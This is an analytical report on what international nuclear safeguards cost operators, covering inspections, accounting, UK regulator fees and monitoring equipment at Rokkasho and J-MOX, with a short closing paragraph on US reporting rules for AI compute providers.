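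The compromise may not have saved European operators much time. Euratom's inspectors were to spend more days at each plant than the IAEA's, and the paragraph 80 ceiling applies only to the IAEA. If the two teams came separately, a plant with 20 days of IAEA inspection would have more than 40 days of inspection in total. Joint visits reduce the disruption, but the plant still has to accommodate both teams. A company worried about spies from hostile countries may still have found the extra days with European inspectors worthwhile.

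### Why routine visits have become rarer

Iraq's secret nuclear program, discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, showed that inspectors could check all the material a country declared and still miss a weapons effort. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board therefore approved the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a country's safeguards agreement. Countries that adopt it must declare more, including uranium mines, some research and plans for future nuclear activities, and must give inspectors access to more places.

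With this information, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. This usually takes several years of additional scrutiny. The IAEA can then relax some of its routine checks under what it calls "integrated safeguards".

To make a bomb from used reactor fuel, a country first has to extract the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. If the country could have a secret plant, inspectors need to notice missing fuel quickly, so the IAEA used to check the fuel every three months. Once the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists, it can take up to a year to notice, so it can drop the quarterly visits and keep only the yearly inventory check.

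Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* that ending these quarterly inspections has saved several hundred inspection days at light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. An early estimate put the total saving from integrated safeguards at about 5 percent of all inspection days, and about 20 percent for reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. IAEA inspectors spent about 8,200 days at nuclear sites in 1993, and 5 percent of that is about 400 days, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

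The saving for a single reactor is modest. If a saving of 400 inspector-days a year were spread over 100 reactors, each operator would host four fewer inspector-days a year.

Finland receives much less inspection than the limit allows. Its nuclear regulator, STUK, reported that integrated safeguards had significantly reduced international inspections since 2008, to about 25 days a year in 2014, and gave the same figure for 2018. That figure covers inspectors from both the IAEA and the European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards. The IAEA's allowance for the four power reactors Finland had in operation at the time was 200 days, so the two inspectorates' combined total was about an eighth of what the IAEA alone was allowed at the reactors.

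The effect is harder to see worldwide, because more plants and more material have come under safeguards. In the IAEA's annual figures since 1980, each additional country under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspection days a year, after allowing for several other factors. That is too large to be the saving in a typical country. Across the 69 countries under integrated safeguards in 2022, it would total about 12,000 days, far more than the IAEA's inspectors spent at nuclear sites in all of 1993. In the same figures, each additional country with an Additional Protocol is associated with an increase of similar size. A reduction from integrated safeguards is plausible, but 176 days is not a reliable estimate of what an operator saves.

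### Is this a relief for operators?

Reactor operators probably spend less time on international inspections than they used to, but the remaining visits are less predictable. The IAEA has replaced some scheduled visits with random inspections between the yearly inventory checks. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a reactor used to have three scheduled visits a year and now has a one-in-three chance of a single random one. The expected number of visits falls by almost 90 percent, but because the operator can't plan around the dates, someone who knows the records and can escort inspectors has to be available all year.

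The Additional Protocol also allows visits at short notice, normally 24 hours. When inspectors are already on a site for another purpose, they can ask to see another building there on as little as two hours' notice. An operator who previously had to prepare only the strategic points may also need to think about the rest of the site.

Some of the new work falls on organizations that never had routine inspections. INFCIRC/153 doesn't apply safeguards to uranium mining, for example, but the Additional Protocol requires states to declare their mines. A mining company may therefore have new reporting duties with no reduction in inspections to offset them, while a power company in the same country hosts fewer inspectors under integrated safeguards.

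National inspections may continue unchanged too. In Finland, STUK kept its own program of about 40 inspections and 60 inspection days a year, more than twice the number of international days. Some of these visits may coincide with international ones. Even so, a Finnish operator would notice a cut in IAEA visits less than one would expect from the international figures alone.

Cooley and colleagues list a lighter burden on operators as a benefit of more efficient safeguards, but they found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented the savings. Some of the measures they describe help the IAEA more than the companies. Regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo doubled the inspection days each inspector based there could carry out, but this doesn't shorten a plant's inspections. In another case, an operator organized its work at three facilities so that one team could inspect all of them.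 The IAEA needed fewer inspectors, but the operator had to do the planning.

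## What do accounts, reports and escorts cost a nuclear operator?

A nuclear operator spends far more time on safeguards than a chemical company spends on CWC declarations, mainly because the accounting goes on all year. The official US estimate is almost 800 hours a year for each plant the IAEA has selected, compared with about five for an acetone plant. Officials estimated in 2017 that safeguards work cost the British nuclear industry £5.5 million a year, or about £55,000 per facility. Since April 2022 British operators have also paid most of their regulator's safeguards costs, which probably exceed the cost of the work itself. How much of this is an added cost depends on what a plant would do without safeguards.

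### The operator's year

A British factory that makes reactor fuel has duties under *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*. The operator must first declare the plant's "basic technical characteristics", a description of its design, and must report later changes. It must also write an accountancy and control plan, which sets out who is responsible for the nuclear accounts and how they do the work, and run the plant according to that plan.

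Most of the routine work is measuring and bookkeeping. Britain must report changes in each accounting area's stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month, so the operator has to send its figures to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, before then. A factory with three accounting areas supplies data for 36 such reports a year.

The operator also has to count the nuclear material it holds, usually once a year. Britain then has 30 days to send the IAEA a balance that compares the count with the records. When Britain was planning its new regime, operators expected to spend £10,000 to £60,000 in total on an opening inventory taken from their records. A physical count would have cost them significantly more, according to the consultation draft of *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an assessment by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy.

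In the United States, a selected plant must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if it may have lost more than a specified amount of material. It must also give advance notice of certain imports and exports, and answer within 20 days if the NRC asks it to clarify a report.

When IAEA inspectors visit a US plant, an NRC employee must accompany them. If the inspectors arrive unannounced, the plant has to call the NRC, which checks who they are. The plant's own staff still have to find the records, show the inspectors around and operate any equipment.

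### What would the plant do anyway?

A fuel factory would keep careful accounts even if the IAEA didn't exist, because enriched uranium is expensive and too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. The table gives a rough division of the work.

| Task | Reasons to do it without safeguards | What safeguards add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the plant | Safety licensing | A separate declaration, with updates |
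| Measuring and recording | Cost control, safety, protection against theft | Set accounting areas and rules for keeping records |
| Reporting shipments | Invoices and customs | Standard formats, deadlines and advance notice |
| Stocktaking | Financial accounts and security | Timing and methods that suit inspectors |
| Hosting safeguards inspectors | None | All of it |

BEIS likewise said that operators were "not starting from nothing" on the control plan, because they already had written procedures for much of what it would contain.

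### American estimates, then and now

The United States accepts IAEA safeguards on civilian plants voluntarily, under an offer it made in 1967. Before the US rules took effect, the NRC commissioned Pacific Northwest Laboratory to estimate what they would cost companies. *Estimated Incremental Costs for NRC Licensees to Implement the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (July 1979) covered only costs beyond what companies were already spending.

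The laboratory sent 25 license holders a questionnaire and a list of assumptions, and collected most of the answers by telephone. It combined the answers with its own cost analyses to produce totals for the industry. US consumer prices have risen about 4.4-fold since then.

| Cost to the whole industry | In 1979 | In 2025 prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting up, once | $1.9–7.2 million | $8.4–32 million |
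| Accounting and reporting, per year | $0.5–1.4 million | $2.2–6.2 million |
| Hosting inspections, per year | $80,000–160,000 | $350,000–710,000 |

Accounting and reporting cost about six times as much as hosting inspections at the low end of the ranges and almost nine times as much at the high end.

The ranges are wide partly because the rule was still a proposal. The start-up estimates are the most uncertain, with the high figure almost four times the low one. A company whose records already contained the right data might have needed little more than new forms, while another might have had to reorganize its accounts. Companies also gave their estimates in staff time, dollars or both, which makes them harder to combine. The range for hosting is probably narrower because the study assumed a limited amount of inspection. Some companies may have given high estimates in the hope of influencing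 the rule.

This forecast is hard to check because the IAEA has selected so few American plants. According to the NRC's 2026 *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, four of the 256 eligible license holders are currently selected, and the NRC expects a fifth. The four are probably the three fuel factories and one enrichment plant that the NRC consulted about the estimate.

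The NRC estimates that each selected plant spends 780 hours a year on material control and accounting and 12 hours on design information. That is about 20 weeks' work for one person. Across five plants and a few small holders of nuclear material, the total is 4,026 hours, which the NRC values at $1,276,242.

The dollar figure is probably too high because it uses $317 an hour, the rate the NRC charges for its own professional staff. At that rate, a plant's 792 hours come to about $251,000. At $56.52 an hour, the federal pay rate that the Commerce Department uses for CWC paperwork, they come to about $45,000. The lower rate leaves out benefits and overhead, so a plant's real cost is probably somewhere in between.

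The number of hours is uncertain too. The NRC (1995) estimated 800 hours for each of five record-keepers, when the IAEA wasn't selecting any NRC-licensed plants for inspection. The NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) gives an estimate of 400 hours per license holder, and the current estimate is almost 800 again. Such large changes suggest that the figures come more from officials' judgment than from timesheets.

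The 2026 estimate also excludes standard reports on transfers and inventories and the about 180 reports a year that some 30 license holders file under the Additional Protocol, all of which come under separate approvals. It includes no hours for hosting inspectors, although the NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), the public notice of the renewal, lists admitting them among a plant's duties.

### Britain's exit from Euratom

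When Britain left the European Union, it also left Euratom, whose inspectors had been visiting British nuclear sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the inspections at the end of 2020. The government's estimates of what the change would cost operators differed by a factor of about 70, depending on what it compared the new regime with.

| What the estimate counts | Yearly cost to British operators |
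| --- | --- |
| All safeguards work, at Euratom's standard | £5.5 million |
| The same, minus work that other regulation requires | £4.7 million |
| Work needed only for the IAEA's standard, minus the same amount | £1.8 million |
| Only what changed when Britain left Euratom | £60,000–100,000 |

The first three rows come from *Nuclear Safeguards Bill* (2017), a review by Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates. The last comes from the final version of BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018). The last figure is the relevant one for how much an operator's budget would rise after Brexit, but the £1.8 million and £4.7 million estimates are more useful for the cost of safeguards themselves. Even these may be too high, because they exclude £0.8 million for work that other regulation requires but include work that a plant would do anyway for commercial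 reasons.

The government also compared the new regime with having no safeguards at all. Without safeguards, Britain could no longer have traded in nuclear material, and its power stations would have closed once they ran out of fuel. By that standard, safeguards save operators a great deal of money. That is a good reason to have them, but the comparison doesn't show how many accountants a plant needs.

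Of the £5.5 million, £3.0 million was for monitoring and reporting and £2.5 million was for preparing for and hosting inspections. There were about 216 inspections a year, so preparing for and hosting each one cost about £11,600, somewhat more than US chemical plants report for theirs. The inspections took place at only about 100 British nuclear facilities, so each facility had about two a year on average.

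Under the IAEA's standard, officials assumed half as many inspections, each taking a quarter of the staff time:

£2.5 million × 1/2 × 1/4 ≈ £0.3 million

That is about £2,900 per inspection. Monitoring and reporting would cost about £2.3 million, only a quarter less. Accounts would then cost more than seven times as much as hosting inspectors, which is close to what the American study found in 1979. When inspectors come less often, operators save much less on accounts than on hosting, because they still have to record every movement of material.

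These totals are rough. The committee found the first version of the government's assessment unfit for purpose and regarded the revised figures as provisional. The 2018 assessment then focused on the change from Euratom and did not refine the £5.5 million figure.

Firms responsible for about 80 percent of British safeguards activity supplied cost estimates, which BEIS scaled up to the whole industry. Its central estimate for the one-off costs of the change was £650,000, including £590,000 for writing the new control plans.

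The government forecast its own set-up costs much less accurately. Its estimate rose from £2.5 million in October 2017 to about £12 million in July 2018 and £28 million that November. Part of the last increase came from counting the full cost of the transition period.

### Paying for the regulator

While Britain was in Euratom, taxpayers paid for the inspectors through the EU budget. The government paid for the first 15 months of the British regime that replaced Euratom's, then passed most of the cost to operators. *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (BEIS, 2020) forecast a cost of £123 million over ten years, including a 20 percent allowance in case the estimates were too optimistic. About £60 million was for inspection and assessment, and £50 million was for the regulator's own accountancy work, such as checking operators' reports and passing them to the IAEA.

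The final charges were lower. According to BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (2021), the regime costs about £9.5 million a year to run, and the government pays about £1.4 million of that. Operators therefore pay about £8.1 million. The last column below divides this amount in the proportions BEIS forecast in 2020.

| Operator | Ten-year forecast | Approximate yearly charge |
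| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellafield | £59 million | £4.1 million |
| Capenhurst | £26 million | £1.8 million |
| EDF | £9 million | £0.6 million |
| Springfields | £9 million | £0.6 million |
| Dounreay | £9 million | £0.6 million |
| Magnox | £6 million | £0.4 million |
| Small holders | £6 million | Exempt |

These yearly charges are approximate. They total slightly more than £5 million for the three state-owned operators (Sellafield, Dounreay and Magnox), while BEIS expected slightly less.

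The fees probably cost operators more than their own safeguards work does. If that work still costs about £5.5 million, the fees raise the industry's total to about £13.6 million a year without adding any inspections. But the state-owned sites pay more than 60 percent of the fees, and the government funds those sites, so much of the money only moves between public budgets.

The charge depends more on the type of plant than on the size of the company. EDF ran all of Britain's nuclear power stations, yet its forecast charge was about a third of the Capenhurst enrichment plant's. One likely reason is that inspectors can count reactor fuel, which comes in sealed assemblies, but have to measure the uranium gas in an enrichment plant.

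The charge is small for a power station compared with its revenue from electricity, which sites that are closing down don't have. EDF's share comes to about £41,000 for each of the 15 reactors Britain had in 2017. A 600-megawatt reactor that runs 80 percent of the time and sells its electricity at £50 per megawatt-hour earns about £210 million a year, so the charge is about 0.02 percent of its revenue.

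An operator's share of the regulator's costs depends on how much time the regulator's staff spend directly on it. The regulator divides its overheads and general work in the same proportions, so an operator whose accounts raise many questions pays more of those too. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, but their bills also depend partly on how thorough the regulator decides to be.

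BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations* (2021) reports that the operators who would have to pay objected, arguing that the state should pay because safeguards fulfill its international obligations. The government replied that the industry couldn't exist without regulation, that operators already paid for safety and security regulation, and that Finland and Canada charged their operators too. It made one small concession, agreeing to pay another £0.6 million a year for some international reporting.

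The fees make it difficult to check the 2018 forecast of what the new regulations would cost. The forecast implied a total of about £0.7 million to £1.1 million for all operators over the first two and a half years. But in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), most operators that gave a figure put their own costs at £400,000 to £900,000 each over that period. Two or three such operators would together have spent the full amount forecast for the whole industry.

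Some of those answers may include fees, which began 15 months before the period ended. An operator of EDF's size would pay about £770,000 in fees over 15 months, enough to explain an answer in that range. Still, the complaints about control plans suggest that the forecast was too low. Operators said the plans took a lot of resources to write and maintain, questioned how much detail the regulator wanted, and thought the plans' scope had grown since the government first described them.

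The review recommended clarifying the rules on control plans but put off addressing the burden they create. It also proposed removing some redundant rules and requiring operators to give 15 days' notice before exporting nuclear material, instead of seven. In August 2025 the government opened a consultation, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2025), on changes based on the review.

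### Small holders and small reactors

Britain's fee exemption covers sites with less than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, unless they are reactors, fuel factories or certain other kinds of plant. The exemption costs the government about £5.7 million over ten years. BEIS feared that charging small holders would discourage them from attending the regulator's workshops or asking for advice early, and that accidental violations would then cost everyone more.

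Some hospitals hold small amounts of nuclear material for medical use. BEIS expected hospitals with reporting duties to spend two to five hours a year on those duties. Its central estimate of the cost was £70,000 a year for 1,200 hospitals, or about £58 each. Before that, a one-off application would take three to 12 hours. Schools have to read the rules but are exempt if they hold very little material.

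The United States has about six small holders in its Caribbean territories, which are covered by a separate safeguards agreement. At first, a protocol suspended almost all of their reporting and access duties, according to the Federal Register (2018). The United States amended the protocol in 2006, after the IAEA raised concerns about arrangements of this kind. The NRC now estimates that compliance takes each holder eight hours a year, about 1 percent of its estimate for a selected fuel factory. That time is worth about $450 at the federal pay rate or $2,500 at the NRC's own rate.

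Small reactors don't get the same relief in Britain, because no reactor qualifies for the fee exemption, however little material it holds. The British and American estimates don't include a separate figure for small reactors. The fee depends on the regulator's time, not on the electricity sold, so small reactors could pay more relative to their income. If a reactor with a tenth of a large one's output took as much of the regulator's time, it would pay ten times as much per megawatt-hour, or about 0.2 percent of its revenue in the example above.

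## What do installed equipment and lost operating time cost a nuclear plant?

At an ordinary power reactor, the IAEA's cameras and seals probably cost less than one day of lost electricity sales. Inspectors do most of their counting while the reactor is shut down for refueling, so they reduce production only if they delay the restart. Plants that process plutonium in bulk are much more expensive to monitor. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, and the IAEA couldn't pay for them by itself. Some of the expense came from altering systems that engineers had designed without knowing what inspectors would need.

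### What inspectors leave behind

If inspectors count the used fuel in a storage pond and a camera then shows that nobody has moved it, they don't have to count it all again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". The table shows the usual arrangements, which vary between plants.

| Equipment | What it does | Who usually provides it | What the operator supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
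| Seal | Shows whether anyone has opened a door, container or reactor vessel | IAEA | A place to attach it, and warning before breaking it |
| Camera | Records movements in a store or along a route | IAEA, sometimes with the state | A mount, lighting, power and a clear view |
| Radiation detector | Registers nuclear material that passes or sits nearby | IAEA, state or operator | Space, power and sometimes an opening in a shielded wall |
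| Unattended measurement station | Identifies, weighs or measures items with no inspector present | IAEA, state or operator | Floor space and changes to the production line |
| Remote data link | Sends encrypted readings to the inspectors' office | IAEA or state | Cable routes and room for equipment cabinets |

Repairs in a radioactive area can mean protective clothing, an escort and a wait until it is safe for technicians to enter.

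The IAEA has more than 100 kinds of systems for measuring nuclear material without taking samples, according to the American Nuclear Society. They range from portable detectors to large installations that run unattended. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the systems at Rokkasho, including detectors that check for both neutrons and gamma rays where used fuel enters the plant. Fuel gives off both, while used metal parts from a reactor give off only gamma rays, so inspectors can tell them apart without being there.

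At a large plant, the inspection equipment can have several owners. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which owns Rokkasho, is building a factory called J-MOX next door to turn the recovered plutonium into reactor fuel. J-MOX will have more than 20 unattended measurement systems and over 50 cameras. Chew, Emmer and colleagues explain in *J-MOX Project* that the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL will each own and maintain some of the equipment, and that each hires its own suppliers. JNFL also helps to install the equipment.

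Cameras are a fairly small expense. Findlay's *What Price Nuclear Governance* (2016) gives an estimate of €7 million for replacing 200 to 250 old IAEA cameras, or €28,000 to €35,000 each. At that price, ten cameras at a reactor would cost about €300,000, and Rokkasho's 70 would cost €2.0 million to €2.5 million. Mounts, cables and staff time, the items an operator is most likely to pay for itself, may add a good deal to this.

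### When does an inspection stop production?

Most power reactors have to shut down every year or two to replace some of their fuel. Inspectors check the fuel in the open reactor and the storage pond during the shutdown. Once the operator closes the reactor, a seal or camera can show whether anyone has reopened it. The shutdown would have happened anyway, so the operator loses production because of safeguards only if the inspectors arrive late or find a problem that delays the restart.

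Such a delay would cost the 600-megawatt reactor in the previous section £30,000 of revenue an hour, or £720,000 a day, if its electricity sells at £50 per megawatt-hour. One day's loss is more than 17 times the £41,000 that operators pay each year for each British reactor toward the regulator's safeguards work. An operator therefore has good reason to care more about whether inspectors are on time than about the fee.

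Some reactors, such as Canada's CANDU design, are refueled while running. Their operators don't lose operating time to refueling, but inspectors can't wait for a shutdown to count the fuel, so they need instruments that register it as it leaves the reactor.

A fuel factory usually stops moving material for its yearly stocktaking, because uranium passing between machines is hard to count. Under criteria the IAEA described in the 1990s, inspectors at a factory making low-enriched fuel verify at least 20 percent of the incoming material during the year. They also verify the whole stock once a year, when the operator closes its books. They use statistical sampling, so they don't measure every item.

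Counting an entire stocktaking shutdown as a safeguards cost overstates what safeguards cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory ships 500 tonnes of fuel a year, charges $300 a kilogram for making it, and stops for five days to take stock. If it would have needed four days for its own count, safeguards are responsible for only one. A day's output is worth about $410,000, but a factory with spare capacity can make up for it later and may lose little more than some overtime pay.

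An enrichment plant runs continuously. Its centrifuges separate uranium gas in long chains called cascades, and stopping them can damage the machines. The cascades hold little uranium at any one time, so under the approach described by the IAEA, inspectors balance the accounts outside the cascade area by checking the containers of uranium going in and coming out. They also make a limited number of unannounced visits inside to check that the plant isn't making highly enriched uranium. Production can continue during inspections, but the operator must be ready at short notice to let inspectors in without revealing how its centrifuges work.

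Reprocessing plants are the hardest to check without interrupting them, because they dissolve the used fuel in acid, which leaves most of the material as liquid in tanks and pipes. Older, smaller plants ran in short campaigns, and inspectors could take inventory more easily when the operator emptied the equipment between campaigns. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, point out that a large plant in continuous operation does not have these breaks.

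If such a plant had to empty its equipment for two days every month, it would lose 24 days a year, or 12 percent of its production if it was meant to run 200 days a year. An operator may therefore accept a lot of monitoring equipment if the equipment lets inspectors take inventory while the plant is running.

### Rokkasho's monitoring systems

JNFL designed Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, eight times as much as Japan's earlier plant at Tokai. About 1 percent of used fuel is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. A measurement error of 0.1 percent would equal 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Measurements alone could not reliably detect a theft of that size, so the designers of the safeguards system added continuous monitoring of almost the whole process.

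Rokkasho's systems follow the plutonium from one end of the plant to the other:

- Eighteen cameras watch the used fuel as it arrives and while it is in storage.
- Inspectors' own pressure instruments measure the liquid in the 12 most important tanks, with an uncertainty of 0.05 percent in the volume.
- For another 80 tanks, inspectors mostly receive a copy of the signal from JNFL's own instruments.
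- In the final stage, 142 neutron detectors show how much plutonium is in the sealed boxes where machines turn it into powder.

These systems let JNFL and the inspectors draw up frequent balances of material while it is still flowing. JNFL must be able to declare its inventory almost immediately, so its measuring, data and accounting systems have to work together. JNFL built scale models of two pieces of equipment to learn how to calculate the amount of plutonium inside the equipment while it was running.

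The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost. Ehinger and Johnson write that an operator should expect to carry "the largest burden", but they don't give a total or say what JNFL paid. The company's work included helping to calibrate tanks, building test equipment and sending an expert to work with the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors selected almost 100 tanks as relevant to safeguards and observed three full rounds of calibration for the most important ones. That work was slow, and some of it took place in rooms that JNFL would later seal permanently.

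Safeguards are expensive for the government too. The Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out safeguards inspections and sample analysis for Japan, has 160 staff and a budget of $30 million a year, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. Those figures cover the whole country, so Rokkasho accounts for only part of them.

Even a very large safeguards bill would look small compared with the price of the plant. *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, an interview with Johnson by the recruitment firm Thomas Thor, puts the construction project at $31 billion. One percent of that, $310 million, would buy about 9,000 cameras at the prices above.

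Delay could cost more than the equipment. At 3 percent interest, $31 billion tied up in an idle plant costs about $2.5 million a day, or nearly $80 million a month. Ehinger and Johnson list schedule disruptions among the burdens on JNFL but don't say how long they lasted. Safeguards work continued while the plant waited for safety upgrades after the 2011 earthquake, so that work may have added little to the delay.

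JNFL's shareholders may not have paid much of this cost. According to *Rokkasho Redux*, an analysis from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Japanese power companies pay a yearly reprocessing fee whether or not the plant operates. Their customers therefore cover the cost of its repeated postponements, and probably most of JNFL's safeguards spending. A company that couldn't pass on its costs this way would have a stronger reason to resist expensive equipment.

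### What went wrong at Rokkasho

From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA discussed how to monitor a plant of this size. They recommended, among other things, that inspectors share the operator's instruments where money or space was short. Sharing seemed likely to save money, since one set of sensors on a tank costs less than two.

But before inspectors can trust a reading from the company they are inspecting, the IAEA needs proof that the signal comes from the right instrument and that nobody has changed it on the way. Engineers call this authentication, and it may require a sealed cabinet around the electronics, protected cables, encryption, and independent tests of whether someone could tamper with the system. JNFL and its government also shouldn't see the inspectors' results before JNFL submits its own figures, because JNFL could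 adjust them to match.

Most of Rokkasho's shared systems originally had little or no authentication. Adding it later increased their cost significantly, according to both papers. Inspectors had planned to use JNFL's system for measuring drums of waste, but authenticating it would have cost too much, so they used a separate detector. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend independent equipment wherever possible, although cramped plants will always have to share some.

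The IAEA also started work too late on the inspectors' data system, which collects readings from across the plant and compares them with JNFL's declarations. Because of the delay, JNFL's declarations needed a new format and the parties had to change how they transmitted data. Both changes were costly.

Another problem with the plant's design was that JNFL's automatic sampling system can't sample many tanks at once. Inspectors could not get enough samples for a proper monthly check, so they switched to smaller checks about every ten days. The operator then had to prepare for inventory checks about three times a month instead of once.

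Tokai's experience was worse because the plant was already finished when the IAEA tried to improve its safeguards. Some early additions were unusable or inadequate. In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that initially covered 28 needs and took about ten years. It concluded that an automatic sampling system would be too intrusive and expensive to add. Installing data cables in a completed plant was "nearly impossible", partly because thick shielding surrounds much of the equipment.

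### Is it cheaper to design for safeguards early?

The IAEA encourages "safeguards by design", which means considering inspectors' needs while a plant is being designed. *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025), one of a series of IAEA guides for different types of plant, says this is voluntary and adds no new requirements. It also says the approach will mean fewer retrofits and less work for operators. Its introduction calls lower cost a "potential" benefit but gives no figure. Johnson and Ehinger also conclude that considering safeguards early in design lowers costs, without giving an amount.

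The case for it therefore rests mainly on engineering experience. Safeguards specialists wrote both Rokkasho papers, and they may notice a costly retrofit more readily than an unnecessary feature that a company paid for early. A better test would compare the full costs of two similar plants, one designed for safeguards and one altered later. Rokkasho can't provide that comparison because it is one of a kind.

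Some early spending is much easier to justify than the rest. If a feature costs *a* during construction and *r* after completion, and the chance that inspectors will need it is *p*, then building it early saves money on average when

a < p × r

Suppose an opening for cables costs $20,000 while builders are pouring a shielded wall and $200,000 afterwards. Including the opening from the start saves money on average if the chance of needing it is above 10 percent. Suppose also that a detector costs $200,000 to install during construction and $240,000 later. Buying the detector early makes sense only if the chance of needing it is above 83 percent. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why a company should probably plan the space, openings and cable routes early and buy the electronics as late as it can.

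J-MOX shows the risk of buying safeguards equipment too soon. The IAEA began planning safeguards for the plant in 2005, when JNFL expected to finish it in 2012. Construction stopped in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, and work on the main building resumed in September 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that equipment may age and software become outdated before the plant opens. JNFL has to store equipment that arrives early and protect it from damage, and someone has to pay for upgrades or replacements. Cameras are less of a concern because the IAEA can use them elsewhere.

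The inspectors' requirements can also change. The IAEA first drafted its approach for J-MOX in 2006 and was revising it as the plant neared its planned opening. A company that had followed the first draft might still have to make changes.

As part of the early planning there, JNFL also gave the IAEA virtual tours of rooms that hadn't been built yet, so that they could agree on where to put equipment. The partners standardized components and software to make installation and maintenance cheaper. They had learned from Rokkasho to treat the equipment as one system instead of designing each device separately.

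Early planning also requires inspectors who know what they need. JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary designs for Rokkasho at a very early stage, but the IAEA couldn't yet say what it needed. By then JNFL's contracts already made changes difficult. Testing in advance didn't catch every problem either. JNFL had an exact copy of the tank that measures incoming dissolved fuel, but the real tank gave wrong pressure readings when it was tested in the plant, and the company had to cut away metal sleeves inside it, "at great cost and time".

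A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must now send the IAEA a plant's design information as soon as it decides to build, as Findlay explains in his 2025 paper. This gives the IAEA more time than it used to have, when it received the information only about six months before the plant opened and builders had largely finished. The IAEA made 676 visits to verify designs in 2023, compared with 2,324 inspections, so operators can expect some of the work to come before and between ordinary inspections.

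Safeguards by design may be most worthwhile for small reactors that a manufacturer builds many times. If adapting the design costs $1 million, that comes to $50,000 per reactor in a series of 20. Any design mistake would also be repeated in all 20 reactors. However, most companies have yet to sell many small reactors, and an early buyer can't count on a series long enough to spread the cost.

### Fewer visits in exchange for more equipment

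The IAEA also has reason to prefer equipment, because remote monitoring can do some of its inspectors' work. Partly as a result, the number of inspectors stayed at about 250 for several years while the amount of material under safeguards grew. At Tokai, inspectors were present on all three daily shifts whenever the plant was running. One inspector per shift would take 1,095 inspector-days over a full year of operation, not counting the additional staff for monthly checks.

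A plant's location also affects the cost of equipment. Rokkasho is in a remote part of Japan, which made unattended equipment more attractive. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that a plant within easy reach of Vienna might rely more on inspectors and need less expensive equipment.

An operator may save only a modest amount of labor by avoiding an ordinary inspection. The British estimate for an inspection to the IAEA's standard was about £2,900. Suppose mounts and cables for new cameras cost the operator £30,000 and last ten years, and electricity and repair visits cost another £2,000 a year. The equipment costs £5,000 a year, so it has to replace about two inspections a year to pay for itself. At a reactor that now has only one or two inspections a year, the operator would need some other benefit, such as a smaller risk of a delayed restart.

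The operator also gives up some flexibility. Rokkasho's software raises an alarm when changes in the tanks differ from expected patterns, so a harmless change in procedure can lead to questions from inspectors. Continuous readings may reveal more about a company's process than an occasional visit, so the parties have to agree on how to protect the data. For safety, the inspectors' data system should have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant.

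Sometimes both inspectors and operators save work. Since 2005 the IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. JNFL therefore spends less time preparing inspectors' samples and filling in shipping forms, and has fewer chances to mishandle radioactive material. Cooley and colleagues note that the laboratory also greatly reduced the number of samples sent by air, a practice that had attracted public criticism. But a laboratory costs money to build and run, and that expense would be hard to justify at a plant that produces few samples.

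### When equipment fails

If a camera stops working or someone accidentally breaks a seal, inspectors may no longer be able to show that the monitored material is unchanged, and they might have to count or measure it again. This can be a nuisance for fuel in an accessible pond, but for plutonium in a shielded store, the operator may have to move each container to a measuring station, using staff and equipment it needs for production.

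Rokkasho reduces this risk by protecting some stores with two different systems. In its uranium store, cameras monitor the route to each storage bay. Once a bay is full, inspectors also lock and seal the rail that the transfer machine uses. If a camera fails but the seal is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the material again.

Suppose each system has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, and measuring everything again costs £100,000. With one system, the expected cost is £5,000 a year. With two that fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.25 percent and the expected cost falls to £250. The second system is worth up to £4,750 a year to whoever would pay for the new measurements. But if both depend on the same power supply, one fault could disable them together, and most of that benefit would disappear.

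Quick repairs matter as much as backups. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping spare modules at the plant and designing equipment so that technicians in Vienna can diagnose faults remotely. But an operator can't replace the IAEA's cameras on its own, and the €7 million replacement program was "totally unfunded" when Findlay wrote about it in 2016. A plant could face extra measurements because the IAEA lacked the money for a new camera. The IAEA repays extraordinary expenses only by prior agreement, so an operator should settle who pays for a failure before installation.

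## What have chip makers and cloud providers already been asked to bear?

No treaty provides for inspections of AI computing, so the nearest evidence comes from US rules on reporting and exports. US officials' estimates of the paperwork are low. They expected one proposed rule to take each of the largest AI companies about 330 hours a year, and another to cost a cloud provider between $14,000 and $93,000 a year. Neither proposal seems to have taken effect, so there are no records to check these forecasts against. The export rules that did take effect can cost a company far more in lost sales than in compliance.

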